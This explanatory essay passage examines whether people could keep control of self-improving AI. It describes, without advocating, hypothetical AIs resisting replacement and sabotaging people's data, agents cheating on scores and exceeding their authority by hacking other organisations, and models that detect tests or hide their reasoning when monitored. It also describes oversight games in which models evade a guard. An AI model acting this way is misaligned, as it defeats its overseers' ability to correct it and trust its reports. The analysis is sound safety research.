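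Competition could also push a reluctant AI to help build its successor. Companies now decide whether to build the next model, and they could replace an AI that refused to help with one that agreed. Conitzer says some people see the companies' own choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody did. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate more easily than people, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show one another their code. He suggests they could also stop people from building better systems by corrupting the people's data or adding bugs to their programs. People might then be safe from a superintelligence, but only because they had already lost control of the AIs protecting them.

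There is little direct evidence on whether current AI systems would hold back from building systems that could replace them. Conitzer asked a commercial AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, and the AI readily did both. But the new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, so it posed no threat to that AI. A better test would ask an AI to build a system that could replace it.

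### What successors inherit in experiments

No AI yet runs the whole self-improvement cycle alone, but parts of it are common. Language models routinely train on data they generated and rewrite the software around them, according to the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026). Researchers can therefore study what passes from one model to another, and what changes when a system trains itself.

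A model can pass some traits to another model through data that seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession. When asked about its favourite animal, it might reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it.

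A person who inspected the training data would have seen only numbers. An obsession with cats is harmless, but if a harmful trait passed on in the same way, removing every mention of it from the data would not stop it.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original numbers unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. If so, successors trained in other ways may not inherit such traits. But this explanation comes from work on open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its training service. Cloud and colleagues also did not see the effect when the teacher and student had started from different base models. A developer might therefore block it by building the successor on a different base model, but a system that improves itself by further training would normally keep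 the same one.

Other experiments have found drift. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by changing their model, memory, tools or working procedures. They measured the agents' safety before and after the changes, mainly by giving them harmful requests.

| What changed | How the agents improved themselves | What happened to safety |
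|---|---|---|
| The model | Models set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them | All the models they tested became less safe, and two that they followed for 200 training steps declined gradually |
| The memory | A coding agent wrote down strategies from its past work over three rounds | It refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4% |
| The tools | Agents wrote tools and reused them later | In over 76% of cases the tools had potential security flaws |

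The memory result is the most striking, because nobody retrained the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent only received notes on strategies that had worked, yet the share of harmful requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another test, Shao and colleagues gave leading models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, records of earlier cases that showed which responses had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of new cases, the models chose what had scored well before, at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. A medical agent whose records favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. This happened without any change to the agent's stated purpose. It had learned to pursue good feedback, which usually coincided with helping people but in this case did not.

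These studies are better evidence of drift in present systems than of what a superintelligence would do. An agent may refuse requests less often because its notes distract it, not because its goals have changed. Three rounds is also a small number. Most importantly, the agents changed in whatever way improved their work, without checking whether each change would preserve their goals, as Omohundro's agent would. Coding exercises don't reward a model for refusing to write malicious code. Developers could add such a reward or restore the refusals after each round, but they would then be renewing control with every generation instead of establishing it once.

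Choosing the best version in each round may not be enough either. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. The usual method keeps the versions that score highest on programming tests, on the assumption that they will also produce the best descendants. Wang and colleagues found that a higher-scoring version can have less potential for further improvement than a lower-scoring one. Something similar may be true of safety, so a version could pass every safety test and still have unsafe descendants.

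### Losses over many generations

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that misalignment could compound as AI systems build their successors. If each generation loses 1% of the alignment it inherited, about 61% of the original alignment remains after 50 generations (0.99^50). If people catch and repair nine in ten losses, about 95% remains (0.999^50).

The 1% is only an illustration. Shao and colleagues' coding agent lost refusals much faster, at an average of about 18% per round, though its makers were not trying to prevent this. The losses also need not continue at a steady rate. If Christiano is right that corrigibility can be a stable attractor, a slightly misaligned system would help people correct it, and small losses would tend to disappear. If a misaligned system hid its faults or weakened the checks on its successor, people would catch fewer losses in each generation. The same could happen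 if people left the checking to an earlier AI that shared the fault.

A system's goals could also drift at first and persist later. Current systems change without protecting their goals, but a more capable one might learn to protect whatever goals it had by then. People would have to correct the drift before that point, because afterwards the system would have a reason to resist correction and be better able to.

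## Do tests on weaker systems tell us about stronger ones?

To correct drifting goals in time, people have to test each generation of a system and judge from the results whether the next will be safe. But every system they can test today is weaker than a superintelligence. If a superintelligence failed its first real test, people might no longer be able to act on the result. The evidence therefore has to come from weaker systems, and people disagree about how much of it applies to a superintelligence.

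### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that what we learn from testing weaker systems carries over badly to stronger ones. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, distinguishes two conditions: Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After.

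They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to test whether he can be trusted as the dictator of a country. He might behave well in the town because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or refuse him the job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament. He didn't have that option in the trial, so his behavior there is weak evidence of whether he would take it.

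Researchers could test a weak AI by tricking it into thinking it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one with a real chance. They also think that being told you have a weapon is different from having built it yourself. A good enough theory of how AI systems think might let researchers reproduce the state of mind of an AI with a real chance in the laboratory, but nobody could test the theory in the case that matters, where the chance is real. The theory might also no longer apply to a system that had since improved itself.

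They add that a theory can pass many tests and still fail outside the range of those tests. Newton's mechanics failed at speeds close to that of light, and the only earlier signs of trouble were small, such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The example shows that such failures are possible, but not that AI is such a case. In an online discussion of the argument, one critic points out that things often keep working in new conditions, as a machine built in America usually does in Australia.

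### Small steps

That discussion followed the post *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, which calls the division into Before and After "anti empirical" because no result from a weaker system could count against it. The post argues that if AI advances continuously, people have more than one chance to get alignment right.

In the comments, an alignment researcher extends this to a series of models, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each slightly more capable than the last and each used in the real world. Bob would be an intern, then a manager, then the actual mayor of a town, long before he ruled a country. For a catastrophe to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher finds this very unlikely and expects smaller failures to come before larger ones. People might still explain them all away, but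 then they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

Another commenter replies that a gradual move from failures people can learn from to failures that kill them "does not change the need to generalize across them". Before and After would differ even if the change took decades, although critics often take the argument to depend on a sudden jump. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* does list a sharp jump in capabilities among the beliefs of Yudkowsky and Soares. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, suspects that the real disagreement is over whether gradual progress gives people more than one try.

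They can, but only under certain conditions. The chess robot described earlier rebels only if its chance of success is above 10%. Suppose five successive generations with the same goal would have success chances of 1%, 3%, 9%, 27% and 81%. The fourth generation is the first to rebel, and it has a 73% chance of failing and so giving people a warning. If the chance of success instead jumped from 9% to 90%, the first rebellion would have only a 10% chance of failing.

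We might get no early warning if a robot is patient. The fourth generation might do better by leaving the rebellion to the fifth, if the fifth shares its goal. If we ignore the games it wins in the meantime, it should wait whenever it thinks the chance of a shared goal is above one third (27/81). The alignment researcher doubts that a model would identify with later models and wait for them to rebel. If goals tend to drift between generations, a misaligned system has less reason to wait, which could make an early warning more likely.

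A warning is also useful only if developers fix what caused the failure. Some commenters complain that developers already see many failures and only patch them one at a time. One commenter wants near-zero failure rates on today's safety tests before anyone builds more capable models. Another worries that researchers who aim for zero will mistake a falling failure rate for progress on the underlying problem.

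The argument about Before and After therefore establishes that some uncertainty will remain whatever the test results, but not that it will be large. How large it is depends on how well results carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, which researchers can at least study by comparing the systems they have.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

People will increasingly have to train systems whose work they can't judge, such as an AI that writes a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this problem at OpenAI by putting a weak model in the human's place. Their experiment had three steps:

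1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions, which it often got wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the "student", on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

If the student only copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization is what happens when it does better. Burns and colleagues measured it as the performance gap recovered:

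PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The "ceiling" is the large model's score when it is trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but the size of the gain varied greatly by task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
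|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Training a series of intermediate models, each on the answers of the one before |
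| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever over 20% | Extra training on the chatbot conversations without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

The last task gave the worst results. It is also the closest to actual alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training with human feedback will probably work poorly on superhuman models unless somebody improves it.

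"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that a student model can surpass its supervisor because it already learned much of what it needs in earlier training, so the supervisor only has to draw this out. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell as further training on the supervisor's answers taught it the supervisor's mistakes. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones.

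Burns and colleagues give two reasons their set-up may be too easy. First, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may imitate human judgement, errors included. Their student models had no practice at imitating small models. Second, the students had been trained on human writing that contained answers to similar questions, but there will be no written superhuman answers to train a future model on. They partly addressed the second problem by testing an image model that was first trained without labels. It still did much better than AlexNet, the older program that supervised it.

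Another difference is that the student had no reason to hide its knowledge. The experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out a stronger model's abilities, not whether a strong model with goals of its own would cooperate.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, finds that the main limits on success come from the supervisor and from what the training rewards. The supervisor has to do well on new cases and be well calibrated, so that when it is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. The student must also not train on the supervisor's answers for too long. People judging a superintelligence's work might well be neither accurate nor calibrated.

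*Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven, according to *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026). But calculating this measure, which Burns and colleagues introduced, requires the correct answers, and people wouldn't have those for much of a superintelligence's work.

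### Supervision as a contest

A supervisor may also face a system that is trying to evade oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between a weaker "Guard" and a stronger "Houdini", and calculates the Guard's chance of winning from the gap between their ratings, using the Elo formula from chess.

Each AI model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues examine how these ratings depend on general ability, measured by the models' scores on a public chatbot ranking. They expect three phases. A model below some minimum ability can't play the game, so small gains don't help it. Above that minimum, its rating rises in a straight line with its ability. Eventually it plays perfectly, as is possible in tic-tac-toe, and further ability makes no difference.

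"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" fits lines to the results of four games to estimate how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that someone has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
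| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The lowest two figures are close to the score of about 9% that a chess player can expect against someone rated 400 points higher.

These estimates already assume that people use the best number of steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Whether more steps help depends on whether the game favours the Guard. Suppose that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability:

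- If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, one step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time.
- If the Guard has an 800-point advantage at equal ability, one step of 800 points succeeds 50% of the time. Five steps of 160 points succeed 97.5% of the time each, and all five succeed 88% of the time.

Small steps therefore help only where supervising is easier than evading supervision. Gradual progress may not keep people in control, since a long chain of weak supervisors can do worse than a single one.

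The four percentages apply only to these games and don't estimate the chance of losing control. The games are much simpler than real supervision, the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. In real supervision, the steps may also depend on one another, since a bad supervisor could approve another bad one. The method is more valuable than the figures because it shows that people would need to measure whether greater ability helps the supervisor more than the system it supervises. In Debate, greater ability helped the judges but not the debaters, while in Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more than the supervisor.

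### Automated alignment research

Some developers hope that each generation of AI will do much of the research needed to align the next. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, tested part of this idea on ten known failures, such as deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a small open model, and built on whatever scored best.

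The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test that the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. This is direct evidence that some fixes carry over to larger models, though even these models were far below the best current systems. Methods that agents had developed against only one test did not carry over well.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. But the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' score is also the best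 of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

In an experiment closer to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already had some alignment training. The two models also scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervisors that are much weaker than the model they train.

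The main limitation is that the agents could work only on failures that somebody already knew how to measure. The study's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Chen and colleagues say that the results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, because each experiment would take much longer.

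*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why research that is hard to check is the greater worry. Even if the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging anything, their work could contain systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they hadn't. Failing to find a solution would be safer, because people would at least know they didn't have one.

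Chen and colleagues also found that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by submitting the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so this low rate may not hold for more capable agents.

### When a model recognises the test

A test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, but breaks it in 10% of all other cases. The tests will show a failure rate of 9.8% if the model recognises 2% of them, and 0.5% if it recognises 95%. The model looks about twenty times safer in the second case, although its behaviour outside the tests is the same.

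Models have become better at noticing tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) compared an early and a late version of a model from one experimental OpenAI training run. The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 2.0% of the early version's responses and 20.6% of the late version's. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so this awareness can grow without anyone intending it. These percentages only roughly measure how often the model recognised a test, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and models often guessed a test's purpose wrongly.

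The same project trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging their work. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the researchers found by experiment that thinking about being evaluated also makes o3 less likely to act covertly, and both models mentioned evaluation more often after the training. OpenAI acknowledges that this increase may have affected the results.

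The published figures give a rough limit on how much of the fall in covert actions could be due to models recognising that they were being tested. In o3, mentions of evaluation rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Even if every additional mention had prevented a covert action, this would explain only about a sixth of the fall. In o4-mini, mentions rose from 0.9% to 5.5%, which could explain about half. The training therefore probably changed how the models behave, unless they often recognised tests without mentioning it. Researchers need to know why a rate of misbehaviour fell, because a better-behaved model and one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour can produce the same test results.

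This problem makes the difference between Before and After harder to overcome. A model that can tell a test from a real situation can behave well in the test and differently in the real situation, however similar researchers make the two. Current models don't seem to do this consistently. Apollo Research found no evidence that they proactively pursue long-term goals of their own, and they sometimes misbehaved even after correctly guessing that they were being tested.

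Tests can also miss problems in the model they examine. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The failure supports doubts about testing, since no gap in capability explains it. It also happened while people could still learn from it, as those who expect gradual progress had predicted.

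Chen and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much developers can learn about one generation from the one before it. Researchers could train a model to predict the failures of generation N + 1 from what developers knew at generation N, and check its predictions against past generations. If the predictions kept coming true, people would have better grounds for trusting tests on weaker systems. The record still would not include the step to a system that nobody could correct, so a prediction for that step would be an extrapolation.

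## Would there be time to correct mistakes?

A warning from one generation of AI helps only if people can act on it before a later generation can no longer be corrected. Developers have to notice a fault, find its cause, retrain the system and test it again. In the intelligence explosion Good predicted, the next generation could arrive before anyone had finished examining the previous one. If progress stays steady or slows, people will have many more chances to correct their mistakes.

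### Three speeds

Suppose a self-improving system takes 12 months to double its capability for the first time, with capability measured as a quantity such as the amount of research it does in a day. The table shows how many months have passed in total after each doubling, depending on how long the later doublings take.

| Doublings so far | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes 12 months | Each takes half as long again as the last |
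|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 21 | 36 | 57 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 48 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 23.25 | 60 | 158.25 |

Five doublings make the system 32 times as capable. They take about 23 months if progress accelerates, 60 if it is steady and about 158 if it slows down. The first doubling takes 12 months in all three cases, so nobody could tell from its length which case they were in.

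Suppose that a safety review takes three months and development continues in the meantime. At a steady pace, developers have nine months after each review to fix what it found before the next doubling is complete. In the accelerating case, the third doubling takes as long as the review, and each later doubling takes less time. If a review began at month 21, the system would double its capability at least twice more before the review ended at month 24.

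Faster reviews would not help for long. A one-week review would keep up until the seventh doubling, but that doubling begins less than three months after the fourth does. Stopping development during each review would help more. With four three-month reviews between the five doublings, the accelerating case would take about 35 months instead of 23, and no review would be out of date when it ended.

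The halving is only an illustration. If each doubling instead took three quarters as long as the one before, the first five would take about 37 months, and the three-month review would be too slow from the sixth doubling on.

The accelerating case also can't continue indefinitely. Infinitely many of its doublings would have to fit into 24 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time, the time for one pass through the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Very fast growth would probably end when nobody could shorten the loop any further. If no doubling could take less than three months, for example, the first five would take 27 months, and a three-month review would just keep up.

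But a minimum generation time doesn't guarantee small steps. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first four double the system's capability once, twice, four times and eight times. After a year the system would be more than 30,000 times as capable. People would have time to review each generation, but the differences between one system and the next would keep growing, so earlier tests would become less informative.

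### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that improvement requires only a capable AI, but developers also need computing power, experiments and data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these needs would slow improvement. Its 22 authors include Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic.

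Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Developers can use better software almost at once, but new chips and factories usually take years, so a sudden acceleration would have to come mainly from software running on existing chips. That might be enough. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs.

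But all those researchers would share the same computers for their experiments. If a company can run 100 large experiments a week, a million AI researchers will give it more ideas to choose from but no more experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work at large scale, and better research might make such predictions more reliable.

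Internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can partly replace it by attempting problems and learning from what works. In biology, they may have to wait for laboratory results, which are slower and more expensive to get.

Progress could therefore be very uneven. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help an AI improve AI, from "broad" capabilities, which matter to the wider economy. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first, especially in tasks where a machine can quickly check its work. This is only partly reassuring for control, because a machine can also quickly check whether a hack has worked, so hacking could be one of the abilities that accelerate early.

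An acceleration could also stall. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, training would still cost half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a "growth spurt". A growth spurt could still outpace the safety reviews while it lasted.

Training runs can take three months or more, which could leave time for a review. But developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this approach can go.

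### Chollet's case for limits

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that the obstacles are more fundamental than chips and data. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary of his 2017 essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". He says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment, not the brain, now limits human intelligence, and that most of this intelligence is in our civilisation rather than our heads. If so, an AI that redesigned its own "brain" would soon run into limits elsewhere in the system.

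In the essay *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet argues that science advances at a roughly constant rate even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He expects a self-improving AI to stagnate in the same way.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over its surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human. He also pointed out that programs had recently become much better at Go very quickly, without redesigning themselves.

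The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to Chollet's use of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats trying every possibility when problems are random. Aaronson calls the theorem trivial. The problems people want AI to solve aren't random, so some methods can be far better at them than others.

The examples of the chimpanzee and the theorem don't address Chollet's point about the environment. Neither does Go, because a Go program can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. His point is strong for medicine, where a cleverer researcher still has to wait for patients to recover. It is weaker for AI research, where the environment is mostly computers, though training runs still take time and computing power for experiments is still scarce.

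### Thorstad and the rising cost of ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the hypothesis that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He concludes that it rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". One of his reasons is that the claim of sustained exponential or faster growth is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have had the easy ones.

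His main example is computer chips, whose capacity has doubled about every two years, but only because companies spent more and more on research. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, one leading estimate is that research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Other fields show a similar pattern. Clancy reviews the evidence in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and finds considerable agreement that constant research effort doesn't produce a constant rate of progress.

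Progress could speed up despite diminishing returns, because AI could also increase the research effort. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the last. If every doubling of an AI's capability doubled the research effort available, the effort would grow much faster than the difficulty, and progress would speed up. If the difficulty more than doubled each time, progress would slow down, as in the last column of the table.

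AI software seems to lie between these cases. Researchers measure the balance with a quantity *r*, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, meaning each doubling of efficiency takes between 44% and 78% more effort than the last. If *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and during a three-month safety review, AI would advance as much as it now does in two and a half years.

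That result depends on full automation and the absence of other bottlenecks, and the estimates of *r* come from limited data. Thorstad is right that such evidence can't establish growth by many orders of magnitude. But people could run out of time to correct mistakes long before growth reached that scale, since the review in the table falls behind when the system is only eight times as capable as at the start.

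### How fast AI is improving AI now

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The tasks that people still do limit how much AI can speed up the work. Suppose that people used to spend 26% of their time on the tasks that Claude now leads. If Claude did these instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster. At a share of 90%, it would go ten times as fast, so the last human tasks matter a great deal. This calculation leaves out any extra research that people would never have had time for. The 35% figure is consistent with Anthropic's finding that AI has not yet produced a sustained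 doubling of the pace of progress.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see this kind of use as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets. Which view is right depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate this. They ask when AI capabilities would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power for training. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The calculation has three steps:

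1. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually brings about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
2. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore increase research productivity by at least 15%.

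Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI seemed to give engineers little or no help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

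The engineers' figure is self-reported, and the economists think it is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in another survey of technical workers, it would average only about 4% per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would average about 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. One of the estimates the economists list has the efficiency of algorithms growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The calculation is useful for showing companies what to measure, but nobody can yet use it to estimate how far away a self-sustaining acceleration is.

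Chan and colleagues likewise say that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They also cite tentative extrapolations on which AI could do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They ask governments to require standard reports and consider outside checks on those reports, which matters because much of their evidence comes from the companies whose staff helped write the paper.

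### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, after agents from both companies had acted outside their authority, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

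The pauses show that developers can still stop training, even when it is expensive and their rivals may carry on. In the model above, a company can't fall behind on its safety reviews if it waits for them to finish. But these companies stopped because limits on their agents had already failed, not because they had reached a planned checkpoint.

For a pause to help, people must also be able to find out whether the model is safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI paused its biggest run after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Even with the extra weeks, they had no reliable way to determine whether Astra was safe. They told OpenAI this, and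 the company released it anyway.

Rodriguez thinks competition explains why companies don't wait longer. A company that holds back for a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators could make faults easier to notice, but gaining more time to fix them would require the industry to coordinate its pace, which no company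 can achieve alone.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, suggests a limit on how fast capabilities grow and a way to shut down dangerous research experiments. In the model, a limit of one doubling a year would turn the accelerating case into the steady one. A real limit would be harder to set because there is no agreed measure of capability and companies could keep a fast-improving system to themselves.

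Slowing AI research would delay benefits such as new medical treatments. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, therefore recommend that the US government prepare now to slow the research if the danger becomes serious, by taking steps that would do little harm if it didn't. They think good preparation might even let AI advance faster than it does today without unacceptable risk. This approach is reasonable while nobody knows which column of the table is right, but it works only if people recognise an acceleration early enough to slow it.

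### Could people recover from a failure?

A delay in fixing a fault matters more when the system is improving faster. Suppose a fault enters the system at month 12, and people need nine months to notice and repair it. At a steady pace, the system is about 1.7 times as capable by the time they finish as it was when the fault appeared. In the accelerating case, it is four times as capable. The difference might not matter for a weak system, but it could determine whether people can still correct one that was close to being able to resist correction.

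Those who expect failures to be recoverable can point to several things that would slow an AI down or help people oppose it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may become superhuman in narrow areas long before they become superhuman in general. Even a generally superhuman system would need time to run scientific experiments and build supply chains. People could also use AI to speed up safety research and defence. In the model, safety reviews would never fall behind if their speed doubled each time capability doubled.

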